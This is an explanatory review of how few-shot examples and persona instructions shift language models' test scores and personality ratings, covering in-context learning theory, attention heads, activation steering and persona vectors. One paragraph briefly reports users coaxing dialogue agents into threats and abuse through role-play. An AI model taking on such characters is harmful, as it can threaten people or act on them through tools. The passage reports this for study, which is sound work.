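# How Examples and Role-Play Instructions Change Language Models' Test Scores, Personality and Values

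## What it means for a prompt to change a model's behaviour

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. Researchers test these models by giving them exam questions and counting the correct answers, or by giving them questionnaires and adding up the ratings. During a test, a model has only its training and the text the tester gives it to draw on. Changing that text can change the score, sometimes by a point or two and sometimes by more than twenty points.

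The context is all the text a model receives before it answers, including standing instructions, examples, earlier turns of the conversation and the question itself.

### A score belongs to a model and a context together

Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing applied to these systems, write the model's basic operation as

P(x_t | x_<t) = f(x_<t; θ)

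Here x_t is the next token (a word or part of a word), x_<t is all the text before it, and θ stands for the weights, the billions of numbers that training has set. The program computes a probability for every token it knows, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

p(answer | context, question)

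Strictly speaking, the question is part of the context. Writing it separately shows which part the tester keeps fixed and which they vary.

A model's weights do not change during a test. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.7 after a bare question and 0.9 after two solved examples. The same weights produce both probabilities. A test score is roughly the average of such probabilities over all the questions, so it depends on both the model and the context, and "this model scores 62%" is incomplete without a description of the context.

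A program that samples from a model's probabilities can, by chance, answer the same prompt differently on two runs, while one that always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) should give the same answer each time. The effect of a prompt is a change in the probabilities, so variation between runs of the same prompt is noise.

Two stages of training produce the weights. In pretraining, developers run the model over a vast body of books, articles and websites and adjust the weights until it predicts each next token well. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given only an exam question, it may well produce another one, since exam papers list one question after another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the second stage, instruction tuning, teaches the model to respond to an instruction instead of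 just continuing the text.

An early example was InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its GPT-3 model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how people compared pairs of outputs, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and further training made GPT-3 more likely to produce outputs with a high predicted rating. The tuned models had the same architecture as GPT-3 but followed explicit constraints in an instruction more reliably. Most models that the public uses have been through both the initial training and this kind of further training, which is why a one-line instruction can now achieve what once took a page of examples.

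### The same question in three contexts

The system prompt is the standing instruction from whoever runs the model. It comes before the user's first message, and the user usually can't see it. A demonstration is an example question of the same kind as the test question, together with its answer. A persona instruction tells the model to answer as a given character, expert or type of person, and using one is called role-play prompting. Persona instructions often appear in the system prompt, but they also work in a user's message.

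The table shows one exam question and one personality item in three contexts. Both are illustrations and come from no actual test.

| Context | Exam question | Personality item |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere? (A) oxygen (B) nitrogen (C) argon (D) carbon dioxide | Rate "I am talkative" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). |
| With demonstrations | Two other science questions in the same layout, each with its correct letter; then the question above | "I enjoy parties: 2", "I speak up in meetings: 1"; then the item above |
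| With a persona | "You are an atmospheric chemist."; then the question above | "You are a shy archivist who works nights."; then the item above |

The right answer to the exam question is B in every row. The demonstrations show that the answer can be a single letter, and the persona adds no facts about nitrogen. Any change in the score must therefore come from how well the model uses the knowledge already in its weights.

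The personality item has no right answer, so the example ratings describe a person. Ratings of 2 and 1 describe a quiet person, and a model that continues the pattern will probably rate "I am talkative" low. A tester who meant only to show the layout has therefore given the model a character by accident. The archivist instruction does this deliberately, so a low rating mostly shows that the model followed the instruction. To find out how much the instruction changed the answer, the tester needs a no-persona baseline, which is the same test without the instruction.

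### Where in-context learning got its name

Before 2020, the usual way to make a language model do a particular job was fine-tuning, which means training its weights on thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put a few examples into the prompt of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and left the weights unchanged. They used the term in-context learning for a change in behaviour caused by information in the context while the weights stay fixed. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, had already used its input text as a description of the task, but with poor results (4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge). GPT-3 made the method popular, and Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, still credit it with the first systematic demonstration of in-context learning in a large language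 model.

The terms zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot come from the same paper. Zero-shot testing gives the model an instruction and no demonstrations. One-shot testing gives it a single demonstration, and few-shot testing gives it a small number, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3, or as many as would fit into its limit of 2,048 tokens. On multiple-choice questions, the testers computed the probability of each option given the context, usually adjusted for length, and took the most probable option as GPT-3's answer instead of having it write a letter.

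How much the demonstrations helped GPT-3 depended heavily on the test. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. On WebQuestions, another test of factual recall, it rose from 14.4% to 25.3% to 41.5%. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best ending for a short passage, many demonstrations raised accuracy by only 0.4 points over none. The score without demonstrations on WebQuestions badly understated what GPT-3 could recall. Brown and colleagues suspected that the WebQuestions questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike the model's training data.

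LAMBADA shows how this can happen. The task is to supply the last word of a passage, but a plain passage doesn't show that exactly one word is missing, so the model also gives probability to longer continuations that make sense. Brown and colleagues recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises with solved examples in front. Accuracy rose from 76.2% with no examples to 86.4% with several, but fell to 72.5% with one. The run without examples used a different layout, so these figures mix the effect of the examples with that of the layout. Yao and colleagues later described in-context learning as highly sensitive to the choice, order and format of examples. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one it has met in training.

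### Reliability and construct validity

If the context can change a score this much, how meaningful is the score? Psychologists, who have long measured things they cannot observe directly, divide that question into two.

A test is reliable if it gives about the same result when the tester repeats it or rewords it without changing the meaning, and if its items agree with one another. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies all three requirements to language models, with equivalent prompts in place of equivalent exam papers.

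A construct is a quantity, such as mathematical reasoning or extraversion, that cannot be measured directly the way height can (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about that quantity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the test GSM8K as an example. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, its task is a set of school word problems, and its scoring rule is an exact match with the correct answer. Either the task or the scoring rule can fail to capture the reasoning. For example, a model that reasons correctly but writes its answer in the wrong format scores zero, so the test has measured formatting. A demonstration that shows the expected format would raise that model's score and make it a better measure of reasoning, so using a prompt to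 raise a score is not inherently cheating.

High reliability is necessary for high validity but does not guarantee it. A bathroom scale can give the same reading every morning and still be useless for measuring height. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The answers were moderately consistent across variations in wording and layout, but the scores did not match how the models behaved in related practical tasks such as writing reference letters.

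Builders of ability tests have often not examined whether their tests measure what they are meant to measure, a property called construct validity. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard test sets) for language models and found that 53.4% of the benchmark articles offered some evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

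### Three questions a tester may be asking

A tester may want to know a model's default score, which measures how the model behaves under the prompt people normally use with it. This score matters to someone about to deploy the model without changes.

Or the tester may want to know what the model can do at best. The best elicited score is the highest that anyone has found by trying different prompts. It matters to a developer who will tune the prompt anyway, and to anyone who wants to rule out a dangerous ability. It is only a lower bound, because an untried prompt may do better. The gap can be wide: *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports about 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a set of software-repair tasks with a simple setup, against 62.2% for the best public setup with the same model. (The better setups typically added computing effort and tools as well as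 better prompts.)

Finally, a tester may ask how much the score varies over a stated set of reasonable prompts. This range across prompts is the highest score in the set minus the lowest. It matters when users will phrase their requests in their own way.

The best elicited score has no obvious meaning for a personality questionnaire, since a 5 for talkativeness is no better than a 1. The default score and the range of scores are still meaningful.

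*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) gives figures that separate the three. The study tested six models from 2024 and 2025 under five prompting methods: the standard zero-shot prompt of a public leaderboard, the same instruction in a different layout, a request to reason step by step, and two programs that search automatically for good demonstrations, one of which also rewrites the instruction. The results below are percentage scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of reasoning across many subjects, each with a margin of error of about three points.

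| Model | Standard prompt | Best of five | Lowest of five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 77.1 | 78.4 | 76.1 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 | 80.6 | 76.3 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.1 | 75.4 | 66.1 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.7 | 68.5 | 56.5 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 62.2 | 71.1 | 60.7 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.9 | 68.6 | 41.7 | 26.9 |

Under the standard prompt, Gemini and Llama score 1.4 points apart, well within the margin of error. The program that rewrites instructions raised Gemini to 75.3% and lowered Llama to 56.5%. Nobody could have predicted that gap from the standard-prompt scores in the first column. Those scores aren't quite default scores either, because people seldom use a leaderboard's prompt.

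The top two models swap places between the standard prompt and the best one, but this is weak evidence of a real change in ranking because their margins of error overlap both times. The effect of the prompt is clearer on MedCalc-Bench, where the model has to calculate a medical value from a patient's notes. Under the standard prompt, o3 Mini scored 34.0% and Claude 21.0%. With the best prompt for each, o3 Mini scored 34.7% and Claude 35.3%. The standard prompt did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, but o3 Mini was trained to reason before answering anyway, so its original 13-point lead was probably due in large part to the prompt.

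A model's best elicited score is provisional because another method may raise it. When Aali and colleagues tried a sixth method on MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o's score rose from 71.1% to 73.2%. That gain is small enough to be noise. The highest of several uncertain scores also tends to be slightly too high, so it is a lower bound on what the model can do only up to sampling error.

Earlier work found the same with older and weaker models. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions for 39 tasks and ran 20 models on them. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's performance by 28% on average and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46%. On one set of simple word tasks, models built on LLaMA matched models built on T5 when each had its best instruction, but scored lower on the average over all instructions. The comparison therefore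 depended on whether the user could choose the wording, and Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that different users need different measures. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a set of Italian tests, adopted their approach and reports a maximum, an average and a combined score for each task.

The problem persists in stronger models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described a rise from 13.3% to 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. OpenAI used the same weights but kept the model's earlier reasoning in the context between moves, and summarised long histories where the official software cut them off. OpenAI was testing its own product and had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, later found an even larger gap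 with a newer model. In its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scores 62.7% when only the notes it chose to write carry over from move to move, and 98.6% at the same effort setting when its reasoning carries over too.

OpenAI argues that its settings are the ones its products use, which is a good argument for treating its score as the default under the definition above. ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies under identical conditions, so a setup designed around one company's features is a poor choice for it. It has decided to put both scores on its leaderboard, with the conditions for each clearly labelled.

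## How examples and persona instructions work inside the model

Demonstrations and persona instructions do not change a model's weights, so they can change a score only by changing the calculation that turns the prompt into an answer. Nearly all current language models do this calculation with a transformer, a neural network built as a stack of layers. The network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer revises. It computes new activations for every prompt.

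In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's list of numbers separately. Since only the attention heads move information between tokens, any effect an example has on the answer must pass through them.

### Inferring the task or the character from the text

A model predicts the next word of a biography better if the earlier sentences have made biographical text more likely and recipes less likely. Models learn to do this throughout pretraining. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that in-context learning is the same skill applied to a prompt. They call the hidden property that shapes a whole document its concept. For example, if a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed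 by "Marie Curie was", the concept is roughly "biographies that go from a name to a nationality", and GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish".

In symbols, the prediction is

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

This is an average over all concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt. The weights come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. With two candidate concepts, the updated odds of the first against the second are the starting odds (the prior odds) multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is under the first than under the second.

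Suppose a model's prior odds that a questionnaire's answers come from a shy person are 1 to 99, and that a shy person is three times as likely as somebody else to give a low rating to an item like "I enjoy parties". Each demonstration with such a rating then triples the odds. Two demonstrations raise them to 9 to 99, a probability of 8%. Four raise them to 81 to 99, or 45%, and six raise them to 729 to 99, or 88%. If a persona instruction raises the prior odds to 1 to 9, two demonstrations bring them to 9 to 9, or 50%.

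| Demonstrations | Probability of the shy person, no persona instruction | With the persona instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 3% | 25% |
| 2 | 8% | 50% |
| 4 | 45% | 90% |
| 6 | 88% | 99% |

Each demonstration provides the same evidence, but the first two add 7 points and the next two add 37. A tester who finds that two demonstrations barely change a score therefore can't assume that two more will be harmless.

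Counting the instruction as part of the prior is only a convention. The instruction is text in the context like everything else, so it could equally be counted as evidence that multiplies the odds by 11, slightly more than two demonstrations do combined.

Real prompts don't read like ordinary documents, though. A biography moves from Einstein's nationality to his occupation, not to Gandhi, so every join between two examples is improbable text even under the right concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept still ends up the most probable if each example carries more evidence about it than the joins can obscure. After n examples, the prompt is exp(n · r) times as likely under a wrong concept as under the right one, where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. (In the questionnaire above, r is ln(1/3), or about −1.1.) If r settles at a negative value, the wrong concept's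 probability shrinks towards zero. Longer examples help because they hold more evidence, while the joins obscure no more than before. The inputs are evidence even without their answers, which may partly explain why demonstrations with random labels can still help.

The proof makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the model reproduces its training distribution exactly and that the concept behind the prompt is one of those behind the training documents. It also assumes that the text comes from a hidden Markov model, a process in which each word depends on an unseen state that changes from step to step. Human writing isn't produced this way, so Xie and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial language that is.

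In-context accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, and it depended on the training documents having concepts. As in large models, accuracy also varied with the order of the examples, and in some settings it was higher with no examples than with a few. The theory does not explain why larger networks did better in context than smaller ones that predicted the training text equally well.

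### The curve in full-sized models

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested the account on models that people use, mainly Llama 3.1 8B, an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion weights. They asked the model whether a statement was something it would say, after showing it up to 128 examples answered in the same character. The five characters included a psychopath, a narcissist and somebody who believes that life has no meaning. In each set of statements, the in-character answer was "Yes" for half and "No" for the rest, so the model could not succeed by repeating one word. The researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to the in-character answer, averaged over 100 random sets of examples.

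They combined this with activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to one layer's activations while the model runs. To find the numbers for a character, they took the model's average activations on one set of prompts and subtracted its average activations on a contrasting set.

The probability of answering in character followed an S-shaped curve as examples accumulated. Steering towards the character moved the curve to the left, so that fewer examples sufficed, and steering away moved it to the right. One formula described both effects:

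log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here N is the number of demonstrations and m is the strength of the steering. The constant b is the log of the prior odds, γ sets how much evidence the demonstrations carry, a sets how much the steering counts, and α is a discount. The questionnaire example above is the special case with no steering, no discount (α = 0), b = ln(1/99) and γ = ln 3.

The main difference from the questionnaire example is the discount, which makes the hundredth demonstration add less evidence than the first when α is above zero. If α were 0.5 in that example (an invented value), reaching 8%, 45% and 88% would take 4, 16 and 36 demonstrations instead of two, four and six. The prior would also matter more. The persona instruction would cut the number of demonstrations needed for 50% from about 17 to four, compared with a cut from just over four to two without the discount. This assumes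 that an instruction adds a constant to the log odds, as steering does. Nobody has yet shown this, because Bigelow and colleagues did not test persona instructions.

The formula predicted Llama's behaviour well at steering strengths left out of the fitting. Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour and at 0.97 with the observed points where the character takes over. Two other models of similar size gave comparable results, as did Llama 3.1 70B, though it took on the characters after only a few examples. The formula also worked when the examples taught a swapped set of labels for classifying financial sentences, though the model needed many more examples.

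These correlations support the shape of the curve. It is harder to establish that the model holds something like a belief, because the researchers chose the four constants to fit the behaviour and did not measure the prior, b, separately. They also fitted the curve to averages, so a single prompt may behave less smoothly. Very strong steering pushed the answers towards an even split between yes and no, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

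### Attention heads that copy and attention heads that encode a task

Other researchers have looked for the parts of the network that use the examples. The simplest known part is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, the head predicts B when A appears again.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a tiny two-layer transformer and identified its copying mechanism from the weights. In the sequence "otter blue heron green otter", a first-layer head at "blue" copies in the identity of the previous token, so the activations at "blue" also hold "otter". A second-layer head at the final "otter" then matches this stored "otter" and copies "blue" into the prediction. One layer isn't enough, because the final "otter" can't be matched to "blue" until the first head has stored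 "otter" there. When Muşat and colleagues let only the three quantities behind these steps change during training, the copying rule appeared as before.

Copying could distort a model's answers to a personality questionnaire. If the context contains "I enjoy parties: 2" and "I speak up in meetings: 1", an attention head at the next colon can copy the numbers that followed earlier colons. The model would then give a low rating to "I am talkative" but an equally low one to "I am quiet", so neither rating would be evidence of shyness.

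A second kind of head, the function-vector head, produces activations that encode the task itself, such as "give the capital of this country". To find these heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, then insert the average into a prompt with shuffled example answers. If the correct answer becomes more probable, the head carries information about the task.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) found that disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than disabling induction heads, especially in the larger models. Many researchers had for some years considered induction heads the main mechanism of in-context learning. The study tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Yin and Steinhardt disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing each one's output with its average, then measured accuracy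 on 19 language tasks with ten demonstrations each.

Induction heads and function-vector heads overlap in behaviour, however. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both, but function-vector heads typically scored higher on copying than 90% of all heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test, disabling heads of one kind but leaving the top heads of the other kind intact. In models above a billion weights, disabling induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

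Much of the disagreement with earlier work comes from the choice of measure. The earlier studies measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows whether a long context helps with ordinary text. Induction heads mattered more on that measure in most of the models. Function-vector heads mattered more for accuracy after ten demonstrations, which is much closer to what a few-shot test score depends on.

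Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven models through training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but none changed in the opposite direction. They suspect that copying helps models develop the more abstract mechanism, though they did not test this by blocking copying.

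These were base models released between 2019 and 2023, all far smaller than today's leading ones. Disabling heads tests only whether they are necessary. To test whether the vectors are enough, the outputs of the top function-vector heads were summed and added to a prompt with shuffled answers, which restored most of the lost accuracy in most of the models.

Examples and persona instructions both seem to work by reusing something the model has already learned. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) tested six models on a task that was very unlikely to appear in their training text: 1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=? All six learned to answer 7 at least some of the time, and the best two were nearly perfect after eight examples.

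Researchers traced how Gemma 2 9B handles addition examples whose answers are all one too high. At each equals sign in the examples, early layers prepare the ordinary sum. The next token is one higher than that sum, and one group of attention heads registers the difference. At the final equals sign, another group retrieves the difference and adds one to the new sum. Adding one takes several heads. One raises the probability of the next number up, another lowers that of the number below, and another favours all larger digits.

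Disabling six of these heads took accuracy on the strange task from 86% to 0%, and the model went back to giving the correct ordinary sum every time. Disabling six randomly chosen heads changed little. The examples had taught the model a new combination of two skills already in its weights, addition and counting up by one.

### Examples as an equivalent change in the weights

Another account compares demonstrations with fine-tuning. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) show that a transformer block given a context produces exactly the same output as it would without that context but with slightly different weights.

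A feed-forward network with one weight shows why. Suppose the weight is 2, and the attention heads pass the network 3 when the question stands alone and 4.5 when examples precede it. With the examples, the output is 2 × 4.5 = 9. The examples therefore have the same effect as raising the weight from 2 to 3, which would give 3 × 3 = 9 for the question alone.

For a full matrix of weights W, the change is

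ΔW = (W · δA) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

where x is the token being processed, A(x) is the attention output without the examples, and δA is the difference the examples make to it. Multiplying ΔW by A(x) gives W · δA, which is the missing contribution. Many other matrices would do this too, and the formula picks the smallest.

The model adds the examples' contribution to its activations, and the formula gives the weight update that would have produced the same result. The stored weights do not change, so the next test begins with the same weights and an empty context. The equivalent update also differs from token to token, so in general no single altered model reproduces a prompt's effect on every question. Dherin and colleagues could approximate the effect with one fixed update, but they tested this on a single-layer transformer trained on linear regression (fitting a straight-line relationship to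 data).

The formula requires only a nonzero attention output followed by a layer that multiplies it by weights. Ordinary transformers also add each layer's input back to its output, so the formula needs a second term, which resembles the lists of numbers used in activation steering. In a ten-layer transformer of this kind, also trained on regression, the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million.

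The equivalence holds for any prompt, even a useless one, and for networks with random weights, so it can't predict whether a set of examples will raise a score. Dherin and colleagues also show that reading a prompt token by token resembles gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training, but they note that any series of additive changes can take that form. The process truly matches gradient descent on the examples' errors only for a simplified kind of attention with specially chosen weights. Their experiment provides better evidence, since the implicit updates in their regression model reduced the error in much the same way as actual fine-tuning on the same examples.

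### Answering as a character

Unlike word puzzles, persona instructions raise the question of who is answering. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) distinguish a simulator from its simulacra. The simulator is the base model plus the procedure that samples its words and the interface around it. The simulacra are the characters it can produce, which exist only through it. They write that with a dialogue agent "it is role-play all the way down," meaning that there is no true self beneath the characters.

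On this view, the helpful assistant that answers when nobody has assigned a role is one more character. A no-persona baseline is therefore only a practical point of comparison. It records the character that the company's training and the current context produce, whereas the shy archivist's ratings record one that the tester assigned. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) notes that the role-play framing also gives people some licence to use words such as "believes" when describing a model.

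*Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) counts writing style, language and ways of handling information as parts of a character, along with personality. It describes a role instruction as making the model favour characters that suit the task. Such an instruction could help on an ability test if it makes the model work more carefully.

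Shanahan and his co-authors point to users who have coaxed dialogue agents into threats and abuse, which shows that a model trained on the full range of human behaviour can produce unpleasant characters. They also warn against taking "only role play" as reassurance, since a character that can send email has real effects. Their account is an interpretation compatible with many mechanisms, and measurable evidence of the mechanism has to come from the model's activations.

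### Directions for character traits

Several thousand activations can be treated as a point in a space with as many dimensions, and a trait may correspond to a direction in that space. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual method, known as persona vectors, which takes the average activations over answers that show a trait and subtracts the average over answers that don't. Adding the resulting vector while the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Researchers have made ten such vectors for the Big Five, one for each end of each trait.

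In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters this way in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five persona instructions for each of 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions with every instruction. They discarded the answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, then averaged the activations from the rest for each role.

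The main dimension along which roles differed was the same in all three models, with ghosts, bards and tricksters towards one end and reviewers, analysts and consultants towards the other. The default assistant was almost at the second end of this dimension, but somewhere in the middle of the other main dimensions. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average role to the default assistant.

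Moving the activations along this axis changed how fully a model took on a role. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. But when its activations were pushed away from the assistant end of the axis, it said it was born in São Paulo. When Llama and Gemma were pushed further, they wrote mystical, poetic prose whatever role they had been assigned.

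In its unsteered answer, the model accepted the job of economist but kept the identity of an AI system. A persona instruction can therefore take effect partially, which matters for testing. The two-candidate calculation above does not allow for such a mixture, and Bigelow and colleagues list their restriction to two alternatives as a limitation.

The axis seems to exist before assistant training. Lu and colleagues took it from the instruction-tuned models and used it to steer two base models as they completed phrases such as "I would describe myself as". Steering towards the assistant end made the self-descriptions more friendly and helpful. Gemma also described itself as less outgoing and less anxious, and Llama as less curious and less creative. Steering therefore changes how models describe themselves on traits that personality questionnaires measure, and the changes differ between models.

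A model can move along the axis without a persona instruction. Lu and colleagues ran 100 simulated conversations on each of four subjects, with another model playing the user. Talk about coding and writing kept the models close to the default assistant. Therapy-like conversations and discussions of the model's own nature moved them away from it. The latest user message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in the next answer's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how much the position changed from the previous answer.

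Users' demands for accounts of inner experience were among the messages that caused the most drift from a model's default character. Some questionnaire items are similar requests, so they might also cause drift. Lu and colleagues did not test questionnaires, and their three models are all open and of moderate size.

### Where the accounts agree and where they conflict

Most of these accounts describe the same process at different levels. The Bayesian account describes what the network infers from the context. Some transformers may store the result in function-vector heads, and steering changes the stored result directly. The weight-update formula restates the overall effect and is consistent with any of these accounts. The role-play account fits the Bayesian one if the hidden concept is a character. Lu and colleagues' finding that the assistant persona lies in the same space as personas such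 as ghosts and reviewers is consistent with both.

The accounts differ on whether a model can learn anything new from a prompt. Xie and colleagues' proof covers only concepts that generated the training text, so it explains in-context learning as recognition. Off-by-one addition is hard to describe as recognition of something familiar. The theory could cover it by allowing familiar concepts to combine, but it is then much less clear which prompts should work.

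Several results count against the claim that models perform exact Bayesian inference, rather than something that roughly resembles it. In the questionnaire example, the order of the demonstrations can't affect exact inference, because multiplication gives the same result in any order, but real models are highly sensitive to order. Xie and colleagues' setting leaves some room for order effects, since their examples are not independent under the training distribution. The discount in Bigelow and colleagues' formula is another departure from exact inference, because a Bayesian learner with their simple evidence rule would give the hundredth example as much weight as the first.

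Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, studied small transformers on tasks with a known exact Bayesian answer. In one set-up, all the training data came from a fixed list of regression problems. An exact Bayesian would learn the list and work out which problem on it fits the examples in the context. Transformers do this when the list is short, but when it is long they behave as if any problem of the same general kind were possible, even though using the list would predict the training data better. When the list is of intermediate length, a network first generalises beyond the list and later in training comes to rely on it. Other researchers had found both effects by comparing predictions, and Aswadi and colleagues confirmed them by estimating what the network had inferred about the problem itself.

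They also found a case where the Bayesian description holds closely. They trained a transformer on sequences of ones and zeros, with each sequence generated by a coin with its own unknown bias. They then gave the model a sequence of 5 ones and 27 zeros, let it continue the sequence many times, and calculated the share of ones in each long continuation. The distribution of these shares closely matched the distribution of biases that Bayes' rule gives.

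The reason for using this indirect method also applies to questionnaires. Suppose two unknown numbers add up to 1. One learner assumes that both are probably moderate, and another assumes that one of them is probably close to zero. Both learners' average estimate for each number is 0.5, so comparing averages can't tell them apart. Asking for the difference between the numbers can, because the first learner expects something near 0 and the second expects something near 1 or −1.

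An average rating of 3 for "I am talkative" is ambiguous in the same way. It can come from a model that rates itself 3 every time, or from one that answers as a quiet character in half of the runs and a chatty one in the other half. A tester can tell these cases apart by running the whole questionnaire many times, each in a fresh context, then checking how much the ratings vary and whether low ratings on related items occur in the same runs.

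## Choosing examples for an ability test

Anyone preparing an ability test has to decide whether to include demonstrations and, if so, how many, which ones, and in what order and layout. In 2020 test designers usually included them, because base models depended on examples to show them the task. With an instruction-tuned model, adding demonstrations may raise the score by 80 points, lower it by 10 or leave it unchanged. The effect depends mostly on whether the examples contain something the model needs that the rest of the prompt leaves out.

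### What a model takes from demonstrations

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model learns from demonstrations how to match questions with answers. They gave the demonstrations random answers, so an admiring film review could be labelled "negative". They tested six models, from 774 million weights up to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt.

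The random labels lowered scores only slightly compared with correct labels, by between 0 and 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Min and colleagues then made every label wrong for two of the smaller models. In three of four comparisons, prompts with these demonstrations kept at least 92% of the benefit over a prompt with none. In the fourth, the score fell by nearly 10%.

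Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict a label from a text. The drop was at most 2 points under a second scoring method, which compares how probable the text is given each label. Examples that didn't pair a text with a label, for instance because the labels were left out, were generally no better than no examples. These models were therefore learning the topic, the permitted answers and the layout from the examples, and much less of the rule connecting text to label. However, some of the models scored close to guessing on many of the classification sets, which left little room for correct labels to help.

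Random labels are also a mild test, because in a two-way task half of them are right by chance and they follow no learnable rule. Researchers mostly at Google ran a harsher test in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). They reversed the labels on all the demonstrations, 16 per class, but scored the model's answers against the true labels. A model that normally scores 90% would still score 90% if it ignored the reversed labels, but would drop to 10% if it followed them perfectly.

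The accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models, dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%, while that of small models barely changed. None of the original GPT-3 models scored clearly below chance, including the one with 175 billion weights, the largest model in Min and colleagues' study. The two results are therefore consistent, because Min and colleagues had tested models that could not yet follow labels that contradicted their usual meaning.

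Instruction tuning, as well as size, affects how models respond to reversed labels. PaLM, a Google base model, fell as low as 31% with reversed labels, but its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never did worse than guessing. When the researchers used the labels "foo" and "bar", which have no usual meaning in these tasks, Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM, by 9.6 points for the smallest version. In this family, tuning made the models better at learning new labels but worse at ignoring the usual meaning of familiar ones. Not all instruction-tuned models resist reversed labels, as the result for text-davinci-002 shows.

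An error in the demonstrations' answer key is thus a bigger risk with a capable model than one would expect from Min and colleagues' figures. Reversing the labels on purpose is also an easy way to test whether the model uses them. If the score doesn't change, the model is answering from prior knowledge. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) also records the model's zero-shot answer to each question as a control, so the tester can see which answers the demonstrations changed.

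### When demonstrations only fix the format

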